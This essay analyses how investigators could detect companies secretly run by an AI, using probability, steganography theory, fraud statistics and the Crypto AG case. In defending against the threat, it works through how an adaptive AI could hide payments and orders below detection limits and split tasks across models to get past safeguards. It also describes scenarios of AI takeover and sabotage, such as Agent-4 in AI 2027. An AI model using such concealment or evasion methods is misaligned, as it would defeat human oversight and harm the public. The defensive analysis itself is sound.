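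If the second test repeats a quarter of the first one's false alarms, its ratio for a firm that has already failed the first is only 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6. Passing a test also counts as evidence. Fronts pass 10 per cent of the time and honest firms 99 per cent, a ratio of about 0.1, so the odds that a firm is a front fall back to about 1 to 1,100 if it fails one test and passes another, independent one. An investigator who runs ten tests and reports only the two that flagged the firm will badly overstate the case against it.

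Weak signals can be combined, but it takes many of them. To raise the chance that a firm is a front from 1 in 10,000 to at least even, an investigator would need four independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, or 14 with a ratio of 2. For most signs of *AI direction*, nobody has measured how often honest firms show them, so any ratio would be a guess. The base rate is also a guess. If there were 10 fronts in the country instead of 100, a firm that failed both independent tests would have a 7.5 per cent chance of being a front.

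### Deezer's two kinds of evidence

The streaming service Deezer combines content detection with traffic analysis. Its detection software looks for inaudible traces that music generators leave in a recording. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 9,980. Deezer sells this software, so somebody else should check the figures.

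Deezer's task is much easier because AI tracks are so common. On peak days in June 2026, they made up just over half of all uploads, or about 90,000 a day. If 90,000 human tracks arrived on the same day, the software would wrongly flag fewer than nine of them. If only one upload in 10,000 were AI-generated, about half the tracks flagged by a detector with the same false-positive rate could be human-made.

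Deezer also looks for fake plays, which people use to collect royalties, because an AI track is not necessarily part of a fraud. Deezer (2026) found that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, depending on the month, compared with 8 per cent across the whole catalogue. Learning that a play is of an AI track therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by up to 65.

Some of that difference may come from Deezer's policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces genuine listening and so raises the fraudulent share. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer removed AI tracks from playlists partly to learn how many people would seek them out. AI tracks account for at most 3 per cent of plays, so even at the highest fraud rate they would make up less than a third of all the fraud, and a search limited to them would miss most of it.

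Deezer treats AI music and fraudulent plays differently. It labels AI tracks and stops recommending them, but it withholds royalties only for fraudulent plays, whether a person or AI made the music. In July 2026 it announced that it would also take down AI tracks that had been used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

Someone investigating AI-run fronts would have few of Deezer's advantages. Deezer has the recordings and the data on which accounts played them, has plenty of examples from the main music generators, and knows roughly how common AI tracks are. Even together, its two methods can show only that somebody used software to fake an audience for machine-made songs, not whether a person or an AI planned it.

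### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the US for more than four hours. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes how many people online immediately blamed AI agents. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes that listed an "AI takeover" among the events supposedly planned for 17 November. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected, according to *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026).

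It would have been a fairly ordinary coincidence. Americans filed nearly 6 million problem reports in the week to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But Walker adds that the previous 30 days had seen three major outages, fewer than the typical five. If major outages happen independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine will have three or more.

The stated causes were also mundane. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and ruled out AI, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The companies and the government said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had occurred. They had reasons to prefer mundane explanations, but nobody produced evidence for any other kind.

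Some of the outages may still have had a common cause. AI tools had found many security flaws, and organisations were hurrying to patch them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, cites a report in which experts blamed most of the failures on patching. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer whom Walker interviewed, thought the incidents had very little in common. Even if the experts were right, that would not show that anyone directed the outages, because organisations that respond to the same security alert can independently break their systems in the same week.

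The number of people who suspected a plot did not make one more likely either. PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, told Sabin that suspected bots had written about 30 per cent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories, and that some had posted identical text. Repeated copies of a rumour count as one piece of evidence at most. Bot authorship was also weak evidence that a post was conspiratorial. During an outage at the software company Workday, suspected bots wrote 34 per cent of the conspiratorial posts and 27 per cent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.26. It would take 40 independent signals that weak to raise the probability that a firm is an AI-run front from 1 in 10,000 to even odds.

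### Grounds for an inquiry and grounds for a freeze

How sure investigators need to be depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a measure does harm *h* if the firm is honest and good *b* if it is a front. On average, the measure does more good than harm if the probability that the firm is a front is above *h* / (*h* + *b*).

A discreet look at public records does an honest firm very little harm. If *h* is a fiftieth of *b*, the threshold is about 2 per cent. Freezing a bank account can destroy a firm that has wages to pay. If *h* is nine times *b*, the threshold is 90 per cent. Two independent flags put the probability that a firm is a front at 45 per cent. That would justify an inquiry into all 181 firms, but not freezing their accounts, which would hurt 100 honest firms. Someone who believes that a single front could make humans lose control of their future would set *b* far higher and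 freeze accounts at a much lower probability. Better tests wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much is at stake.

Courts don't use this formula, and their rules vary by country. In general, reasonable suspicion is enough to open an inquiry, a court may freeze assets temporarily on less than full proof, and permanent confiscation requires more. But the suspicion normally has to concern something unlawful, and it is not generally an offence for directors to do what an AI tells them. Good evidence that the lobbying group lied to a committee about its backers would therefore give a court stronger grounds to act than near-certainty that an AI runs the server company, which might not justify a freeze.

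A judge would also want evidence about the particular firm, since a statistical score may only show that it resembles others that turned out to be fronts. The inquiry is meant to find that evidence, for example by obtaining bank records or interviewing a director.

### Nobody holds all the records

| Who holds records | What they have on the example | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Payments and directors' passports | The directors' instructions |
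| Company registry | Names of directors and owners | Payments and messages |
| Social media platform | Login details of the 40 fake residents | Any tie to the four organisations |
| AI company, if the AI uses one | Prompts and replies | What people then did with them |
| Each director | That director's morning messages | The other directors' messages |

An AI could divide its records further by using several models, so that each provider may see only a harmless fragment. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which attempts to produce malicious code succeeded 43 per cent of the time when researchers split the work between two models, and 3 per cent when they used the models separately.

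Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who study cyberattacks, propose two remedies. One is an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool their signals. The other is a common standard for public alerts, which are currently slow and hard to compare. Anthropic, for instance, reported that the Chinese spying campaign was 80 to 90 per cent automated but didn't define how it had measured this. Under the standard, companies would agree on how to define such measures, name the exact model and focus on behaviour that an attacker can't easily change.

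The exchange would be useful against fronts if it also included banks, because observations that are worth little on their own could then be combined. For example, an AI company might notice that one account writes letters for four supposedly unrelated organisations, and a bank might notice who pays the rent for one of them.

But more sharing means more false alarms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite one study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 per cent unreviewed, and another in which up to 99 per cent of alerts in some workplaces were false. Shared alerts can also lead people to count the same evidence twice, for example if a bank flags the florist because of an AI company's mistaken alert and the AI company then treats the bank's flag as confirmation. To prevent this, each alert would need a record of its original source.

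### Agents that declare themselves

Another proposal is to give honest agents a way to identify themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an *agent identifier* with three parts: a lasting code that others can verify cryptographically, a description of the agent and the people responsible for it, and a registry that can confirm or revoke the code. In their example, a hospital's agent may only submit insurance claims. When it starts requesting a patient's old records, the insurer can see that this is outside the agent's permissions, block it and call the hospital.

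*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) goes further and proposes recording how authority passes from people to agents and between agents. Such a record could be direct evidence of who makes the decisions, if the agents' operators kept it honestly.

A misaligned AI would be unlikely to register for an identifier, so identifiers would help mainly by reducing the amount of undeclared traffic. Suppose a government website for bidders receives 100,000 automated visits, ten of them from fronts. If a test catches 90 per cent of fronts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other visits, about 0.9 per cent of the visits it flags will be from fronts. If 90 per cent of the honest visitors declare themselves and the website can set them aside, that share rises to about 8 per cent. The benefit disappears if fronts can also obtain valid identifiers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues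 warn that attackers may steal, forge or rotate identifiers, and that an agent using an ordinary browser may be indistinguishable from a person.

*Personhood credentials* would instead let people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. If each person could get only one credential and a platform accepted it for only one account, the AI would need 40 real people for its 40 fake residents. That would make the campaign slower and more expensive, and any recruit might expose it. But people could lend or sell their credentials. A system that protected privacy properly would also prevent investigators from using a credential to link one person's accounts across websites.

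Neither scheme would cover a human who fronts for an AI, and company registers have the same gap. If the server company's director types the bid herself, no agent visits the website and there is nothing to declare.

### Privacy and false accusations

Critics could object that pooled bank records, prompts and login details would let whoever runs the system watch every business in the country. Agent identifiers could also reveal commercial relationships, and keeping detailed logs may conflict with European rules against collecting more data than necessary. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that cryptography can remove much of the risk. An agent could prove that it has permission to make a payment without revealing who gave it, and an exchange could learn that one agent appears in several reports without learning who filed them. These methods add cost and are not yet widely used. They also only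 postpone part of the problem, because someone must eventually identify a suspicious firm. Requiring a court order for that step would let an independent judge refuse.

Because AI-run fronts are rare, 99 per cent of the firms flagged after one test are honest and could be falsely accused. These mistakes may fall mostly on particular groups, such as people who write in a second language. In many countries, the law forbids banks from telling customers they have been reported, so the florist might lose her account without learning why.

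One option is to match the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence, as Deezer does, and to require at least two kinds of evidence with different innocent explanations before doing anything that could ruin a firm. The firm should also have a chance to answer, but a warning would give a real front time to move its money. Courts often freeze assets first and hear the owner soon afterwards. That might still be too late for an innocent firm, such as a florist who couldn't pay for her flowers in the week before Mother's Day.

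## How far could an adaptive AI reduce the evidence?

A test that catches 90 per cent of today's fronts may catch far fewer once the AI behind them learns how the test works. An *adaptive AI* changes its behaviour in response to the detection methods it expects. Nobody seems to have measured how well such an AI could hide a group of companies, but researchers have studied the simpler problem of sending secret messages past a watcher who sees all the traffic. They found limits on hiding and conditions under which those limits fail.

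### A bound on every detector

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a photograph. Someone looking for hidden messages compares the traffic with what innocent traffic normally looks like. How well any test can detect them depends on the *relative entropy*, which measures how much two patterns of records differ and is 0 if they are identical.

Suppose 10 per cent of an ordinary company's payments go to consultants. The trading company in the example disguises some of its payments for the lobbying group as consultants' fees, which raises its own share to 12 per cent. The relative entropy per payment is

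0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.12) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.88) ≈ 0.002

If the payments are independent, their relative entropies add up, so the total for 100 payments is 0.2. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses a standard inequality to show that, for a total of D, a detector's false positive rate and the share of guilty cases it misses must add up to at least 1 − √(D/2). Blind guessing gives a sum of 1.

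| Payments | Total relative entropy | The two error rates add up to at least | Sum for the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 68% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0% | 31% |

The bound covers every test of these payments, including tests nobody has invented yet, but it protects the company only while there are few payments to examine.

### The square-root law

The company could respond by hiding a smaller share of its payments. Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the deviation from normal, so halving the deviation cuts it to about a quarter. If the company makes four times as many payments, it must therefore halve the share it hides to keep its risk of detection the same. This means the number of payments it can hide grows only with the square root of the total. In each row of the next table, the best test's error rates add up to about 75 per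 cent.

| Payments | Normal number of consultants' fees | Standard deviation | Extra fees it can hide | Share of all payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.02% |

So with 100 times as many records, the company can hide only ten times as much activity. If extra fees stayed at 2 per cent of payments, 10,000 payments would include 200 of them. That is 6.7 standard deviations above normal, which even a crude test would detect.

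*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and colleagues, 2008) argues that the amount of data someone can safely hide in a file should, under the right conditions, be proportional to the square root of the file's size. Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for a radio operator who hides a faint signal in background noise. An operator who tries to send more than the law allows will eventually be caught or send messages that the receiver can't read reliably, even if the watcher measures only the signal's total power. Resending failed messages doesn't help.

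### When the limit disappears

The square root law applies to a hider who can't match normal activity exactly. Suppose the trading company drops one real consultant for each disguised payment. Its share stays at 10 per cent and the relative entropy of this measure is 0, so the measure reveals nothing however many payments are examined. The hidden amount can then grow in proportion to the number of records. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, think a perfect match is unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because neither side knows exactly what normal looks like. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, found that a similar law holds when the watcher's knowledge is imperfect.

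*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt", since researchers disagree about which models of steganography are realistic and some models have no such limit. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points to one reason why some have no limit, which is that a person who hides data in a file can rewrite the file. A radio operator can't rewrite the background noise, and can exceed the law's limit only if the watcher is unsure what that noise looks like. An AI that runs a whole company is more like the person with the file, because it chooses nearly all the company's payments.

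Experiments with photographs suggest that the square-root law can be too strict in practice. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, simulated a sender who spreads hidden data over up to 4,096 photographs and uses a detector to decide where to put it. A watcher then examines the whole batch, possibly with a different detector. They measured how much data the sender could hide while the watcher was still wrong 20 per cent of the time. The table, calculated from their growth rates, shows how much this amount increases when the number of photographs rises a hundredfold. The square-root law predicts a tenfold increase.

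| Detectors | Sender spreads the data cautiously | Sender fills the safest-looking photographs completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use the same one | 35–50 times | 28–33 times |
| The watcher has the weakest one | 36–40 times | 22–25 times |
| The sender has the weakest one | 10–21 times | 2–6 times |

The sender did better than the law predicts in most cases because some photographs hardly affected the detector, however much data they held. A company's accounts may similarly contain categories that auditors rarely question. But a sender who relied too heavily on a poor detector did much worse than predicted.

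Dworetzky and Fridrich conclude that a watcher generally benefits from using a different detector from the sender's, even an inferior one. Their results support this for the aggressive sender. But when the watcher had the weakest detector, the cautious sender's capacity grew at least as fast as it would have if both had used that detector.

### From messages to money and votes

| Assumption in the basic theory | Payments and politics | Who benefits from the difference |
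|---|---|---|
| The watcher knows what normal records look like | Honest firms vary widely, and their use of AI keeps changing | The AI |
| There are many similar, independent records | A firm makes many payments, but a bill may get only one vote | The AI |
| The watcher sees every record | Banks, platforms and registries each hold a part | The AI |
| The watcher only watches | Investigators can question directors and obtain court orders | Investigators |
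| The hider only has to deliver a message | The AI has to change what happens | Investigators |

The theory applies best to the AI's messages to its directors. Bash and colleagues note that encrypted data arouses suspicion. An internet provider could see that encrypted messages reach the four organisations every morning, but orders hidden in ordinary correspondence would attract less attention. The square-root law would hardly constrain these orders, because they can be very short. Specifying which of 1,000 contracts to bid for takes only about ten bits.

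Money is harder to hide because the landlord has to receive the full rent. *Adversarial Observability and Performance Trade-offs in Optimal Control* (2025) considers a problem closer to this one, in which an operator has to steer a system towards a target while making its condition hard to work out for an adversary who sees only some measurements, such as radar readings. The operator may have to steer less well to hide better. It knows what the adversary can measure, much as an AI could know which records banks keep. The model assumes that the system follows linear equations, which companies and legislatures don't, so it can't be used to calculate how much control an AI would have to give up to stay hidden.

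### The price of independence

An AI can make its fronts act independently, which weakens the evidence that they are linked. Bash and colleagues mention a similar problem in computer networks, where an observer can match encrypted streams of data by their timing. Making the streams look unrelated requires delaying, padding or discarding data, which makes communication less efficient.

Hiding their coordination would also make fronts less effective. Suppose each of the 40 fake residents posts one comment against the switch-off bill, on a random day in the 60 days before the vote. On average, fewer than one will post on the last day, when legislators may be most open to pressure. If all 40 post that day, they may have more influence, but a platform can see the burst. Separate companies also can't share a cheap supplier or quickly lend each other money in a crisis without creating a link between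 them.

Besides helping with concealment, giving the four organisations different habits, suppliers and AI models might prevent the discovery of one from exposing the rest. Mittelsteadt and colleagues explain that conventional automated attacks, by contrast, follow the same script everywhere, so defenders can stop them all with one shared signature.

But the AI's fronts would still share the same goals. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, agents given only a common goal behaved almost as much alike as agents that planned together. An AI could give each front a different goal, but then some of their work wouldn't help it, or might even undo what other fronts had done.

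### People who can talk

Directors who rewrite the AI's letters and make its phone calls hide its wording and timing. But they work more slowly than software, and they can misunderstand an order, refuse it or tell someone about it.

Suppose four people know enough to expose the AI, and each has a 3 per cent chance per year of doing so, by confession or accident. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 per cent. With twelve such people, it is about 67 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is illustrative. The people around Christina Chapman's laptop farm evidently didn't stop it from running for three years.

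The AI can reduce this risk by telling fewer people the truth. Directors who believe they work for a wealthy investor can't reveal that an AI is in charge, but they can still hand over their messages. They may also be more likely to keep those messages, since someone who thinks the investor merely dislikes phone calls has no particular reason to delete them.

### Money and votes have to meet somewhere

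However independent the fronts appear, their efforts must eventually produce a result the AI wants. For example, if a bill to switch off the AI fails, investigators can work backwards from the vote to the organisations that opposed the bill.

Testing only the organisations involved in one campaign could make fronts a much larger share of the cases examined. Suppose 60 organisations lobbied against a bill and four of them were fronts. A test that catches 90 per cent of fronts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest organisations would flag, on average, about 3.6 fronts and 0.56 honest organisations, so about 87 per cent of those flagged would be fronts. If the same test covered a million firms, 100 of which were fronts, less than 1 per cent of those flagged would be fronts.

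But investigators need to know which outcome to examine, and an AI could pursue its aims through many small decisions that nobody thinks to connect. Wanting the same result is also poor evidence of a shared controller. Electricity users and data-centre owners might oppose the bill for their own reasons, and the AI could choose causes that already have honest supporters.

An AI that aims to change a committee's vote can't leave everything as it would have been. But investigators can't test an unusual vote statistically, because the committee votes only once and nobody can observe how it would have voted without the AI. The vote is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for payments and messages than as evidence in itself.

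### Known detectors and unknown AIs

An AI may have read the same papers on detection as the investigators. If it also has a copy of their detector, it can check its own work before anyone else sees it, and the detector's published error rates no longer apply. Dworetzky and Fridrich therefore advise watchers to use different detectors and keep them secret, and note that a sender can't guarantee it will evade a detector it doesn't know.

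Keeping a test secret makes it harder to defend in court. In the Bitcoin Fog case, the defence objected to tracing software that outsiders hadn't reviewed, and a fully secret test would be far more vulnerable to that objection. Investigators might use a secret test to decide which firms to examine, then bring bank records and testimony to court.

Defenders can retrain a detector to recognise a disguise only if they have labelled examples of it, and they have none from an AI that nobody has caught.

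Decoys could supply some of the missing examples. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund research into decoy systems for AI agents, and ask operators of existing decoys to start collecting data on agents. Their proposals concern computer intrusions, but investigators could adapt the idea by advertising a fictitious contract that only a front would want. The examples would come only from AIs that responded to the decoy, and a more cautious AI might behave differently.

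### Old records and better methods

An AI that changes its habits usually still can't change the records that banks and other firms have already made of its activity, so to stay hidden it must evade future detectors as well as present ones. Public blockchains keep payment records indefinitely, and the researchers who traced OpenAI's agents rebuilt deleted wiki pages from an edit history more than two months after the main burst of posts.

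Old records also reveal more as they accumulate. Suppose the trading company makes 100 payments a year and disguises two of them as consultants' fees. In one year the excess is only two-thirds of a standard deviation. After nine years, there are 108 such fees where 90 would be normal, an excess of two standard deviations, which an honest company would reach by chance about one time in 40. If all four organisations did the same, their pooled records would show an excess of four standard deviations. Investigators would need a separate reason to pool those four, because searching enough groups of honest firms would eventually turn up an equally large excess.

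Dworetzky and Fridrich conclude from this that their hypothetical sender should fix the total number of photographs in advance and stop using the account for hidden messages after reaching it. The sender must assume that the watcher will examine every photograph the sender ever sends. Such a limit would seriously constrain an AI trying to run companies indefinitely.

Banks don't keep all their records for ever, and FinCEN plans to delete the ownership data it collected from Americans. Even if records survive, a better method can't recover information they never contained. If the trading company's accounts match those of an honest firm exactly, investigators will learn nothing more from them in 20 years. A new source of evidence, such as a director's old telephone, might still explain what the payments were for.

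### Who gains from the contest?

The attacker may have the advantage because it can prepare in private and choose when to act, while defenders have to recognise something they haven't seen before. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents that carry out cyberattacks to vary their behaviour so much that signatures will be harder to establish and go out of date sooner. They also expect these agents to stay below alarm thresholds and blend in with legitimate AI tools.

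A long campaign can favour the defender because it gives the AI many chances to be caught. If each of 50 actions has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the AI, it has a 36 per cent chance of completing all 50 undetected. If the risk per action rises to 5 per cent, that chance falls to 8 per cent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks, citing research which found that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. However, the 36 and 8 per cent figures hold only if the risks are independent. If investigators wrongly believe, for example, that any firm with a real human director must be under human control, they may miss all 50 actions for the same reason.

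Which side gains probably depends on the type of evidence. An AI can remove signs of automation with little loss by changing its writing style or adding pauses. Links between fronts are harder to remove, because the AI needs at least some of them to move money and coordinate its campaigns. Investigators might therefore trace the lobbying group's rent to the trading company and still depend on a director's testimony to learn that an AI had ordered the payment.

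## Could detection come before control was lost for good?

A director's testimony would be of little use if it came after humans had permanently lost control. Four things have to happen before humans can stop an AI that works through fronts.

1. Someone notices that something is odd, such as a stranger paying the lobbying group's rent.
2. Investigators attribute it, by showing that an AI gives the orders and, if possible, which AI it is.
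3. They convince somebody who has the power to intervene, such as a judge or a minister.
4. That person acts, and the action works.

Each of these steps takes time, and the AI can gain influence while they happen. But they don't have to happen in that order. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face acted before it knew whose agents they were. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day it became public. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

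### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a single number could describe an AI's influence, and humans could no longer regain control once that number reached a decisive level. An AI that starts at 1 per cent of that level needs its influence to grow a hundredfold, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64, doublings. That would take about 199 days if its influence doubled every 30 days, or 66 days if it doubled every 10.

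The time left for a response depends on how much influence the AI has when somebody notices it.

| Influence doubles every | Time left if noticed at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 66 days | 33 days | 10 days |
| 30 days | 199 days | 100 days | 30 days |
| 100 days | 664 days | 332 days | 100 days |
| Year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the AI at half the level of influence, which is one doubling time earlier. That gains a year if influence doubles once a year, but only ten days if it doubles every ten days, in which case a court might save as much time by hearing the case sooner.

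Suppose an AI's influence doubles every 30 days, and control is lost for good after 6.64 doublings, or about 199 days. If it takes 90 days to notice the AI, 30 to attribute its activity, 50 to convince a minister and 30 to act, the action comes on day 200, one day too late. Now suppose the government responds to the first suspicion on day 90 with a mild restriction, such as a pause on new public contracts, which lengthens the doubling time to 60 days. The AI has had three doublings by then, and the remaining 3.64 take about 219 days instead of 109. The final action, still on day 200, now comes more than three months before the deadline. Temporary measures can therefore be valuable even if they don't stop the AI.

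OpenAI's agents made their first successful post on DseWiki 103 days before the Reuters report that revealed them, according to the dates in The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*. In the model, an AI whose influence doubled every 30 days would have reached about 11 per cent of the decisive level in that time. One whose influence doubled every 10 days would have passed the decisive level 37 days before the report. With a doubling time of 15.5 days, an AI would have reached that level on the day of the report.

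This comparison is only illustrative. The wiki agents had no growing influence to measure, and they hid less carefully than a competent front would. The 103 days ended with publication, so they leave out most of the time needed for a political response. Three days after the story broke, Fortune (2026) reported a promise of congressional hearings, made only on the condition that the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November.

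The model is crude. Nobody has measured an AI's influence in this way, and a steady doubling time is an assumption. Growth might slow as competitors respond, or the AI might gain a lot of influence at once from a single vote. The model is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on how fast the AI's influence grows.

### How long people get away with fraud

The evidence on how long people conceal things is much better. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third lasted six months or less, and 5 per cent more than five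 years. The median fell from 18 months in 2016 to 12 in 2022 and has not changed since.

Senior people go undetected for longer, probably because they can override the checks that would catch them. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. An AI that gives orders to a company's directors would have at least as much power over those checks.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips and customers 21 per cent, while banks and other financial institutions supplied only 3 per cent. Frauds found by automated monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for tips and 24 for notifications from the police. This doesn't prove that automated monitoring is faster, since it may catch simpler frauds.

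Frauds also lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report suspicions, compared with 17 months elsewhere. Part of that difference may be because such organisations are better run in general, but it would cost little to offer a confidential reporting line to directors who take orders from someone they have never met.

Detection did not always lead to public action. Victims referred 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement, and 35 per cent of those that did not cited fear of bad publicity. A bank that discovered it had served an AI's fronts for three years might also fear bad publicity.

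Like the North Korean cases, these frauds were all discovered, so the figures probably understate how long concealment lasts. Fronts may also attract fewer tips than frauds do. An employer who loses money has a reason to look for the thief, but the trading company's clients and landlord have less reason to investigate because they get the service and rent they are owed.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to the governments of more than 120 countries, was a front for decades. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, agreed to buy it for about $5.75 million, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the purchase behind shell companies and bearer shares, which required no owner's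 name in the registration documents. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and machines with weakened codes to most others. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded came from Crypto's machines. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The public learned the full story in February 2020, after journalists obtained both agencies' internal histories.

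People had become suspicious much earlier. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, explains why they couldn't confirm their suspicions. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development correctly told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had it build weaknesses into machines for foreign buyers. The police asked an army signals office for help, and it recommended testing a suspect machine. The office didn't get a suitable one until 1982, and a year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

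The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had held one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could report alleged tampering, and the rest knew only rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but reported in May 1995 that they could not identify the true owners.

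But Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who owned Crypto AG since autumn 1993. It told neither the police nor its minister, and it used what it knew to decode other countries' messages. Only the head of the service and one or two others in it knew. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary and adds details from the full text, reports that the head of the successor agency declined to accept a note on the subject in 2017. The defence minister first heard of the matter in August 2019.

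So the police failed to find an answer that another part of their government already had and was benefiting from. Someone who discovered the AI behind the four organisations might have a similar reason to keep quiet. An intelligence service, for example, might prefer to read the morning messages in secret.

Suspicion did not always change customers' behaviour either. In 1982 Argentina became convinced that its Crypto machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. The company sent an adviser who secretly worked for the intelligence agencies. The adviser blamed a different, outdated device, and Argentina kept buying. After the Bühler affair, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately. A newspaper series revealed parts of the arrangement in 1995, but the CIA continued the operation for another 23 years.

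Crypto had advantages that an AI might lack, including the backing of two governments. It also didn't need to keep expanding, as an AI seeking decisive influence would, and expansion gives more people a chance to notice. But Crypto's machines were physical evidence. Two of its own engineers worked out that they could break one model's code by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. A software company controlled by an AI could sell software with no such weakness.

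The next table shows the effect of these delays in the model. The last column gives the doubling time at which an AI starting at 1 per cent would reach the decisive level just as the delay ended. If its influence doubled faster, the finding would come too late.

| Delay | Length | Doubling time that would produce a tie |
|---|---|---|
| DseWiki, first post to publication | 103 days | 15.5 days |
| Median occupational fraud | 12 months | 55 days |
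| Median fraud by an owner or executive | 23 months | 105 days |
| Crypto AG, purchase to the tip in 1977 | 7 years | 1 year |
| Crypto AG, purchase to full exposure | Nearly 50 years | 7.5 years |

### How fast, and how visibly?

People who have written about how humans might lose control disagree about how quickly it would happen and what anyone would see.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that the point of no return could come before AI has any obvious effect on economic growth. Both would follow from progress in AI, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to become cheap enough to do many people's jobs, and companies would have to build factories and compete with established firms. Becoming the power behind a political faction might take only one very capable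 AI, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI might need even less than that. It could win by neutralising the small group of people who want to stop it, since delay would then work in its favour. If respected people were already saying the existing safety measures were adequate, it would only have to support them. As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world economic growth picked up around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

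*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes how control could be lost quickly inside a single company. AI takes over most of the company's research, and a model called Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. Researchers find circumstantial evidence against the model, such as its doing better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests that the noise is disrupting sabotage. The scenario has two endings, which depend on whether the committee in charge restricts the model or keeps using it to stay ahead of China.

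Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) predicts a slower failure. Companies and governments use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, and the results gradually drift away from what people want. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while and the process resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. Some AI systems may also begin to seek influence, at first by being useful and looking harmless. A few might fail conspicuously, for example when an automated company runs off with its customers' money. But if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them address the underlying problem.

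*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any AI plotting against them. States and companies have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI provides the labour, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and as people lose influence in the economy, they can also lose it in politics and culture.

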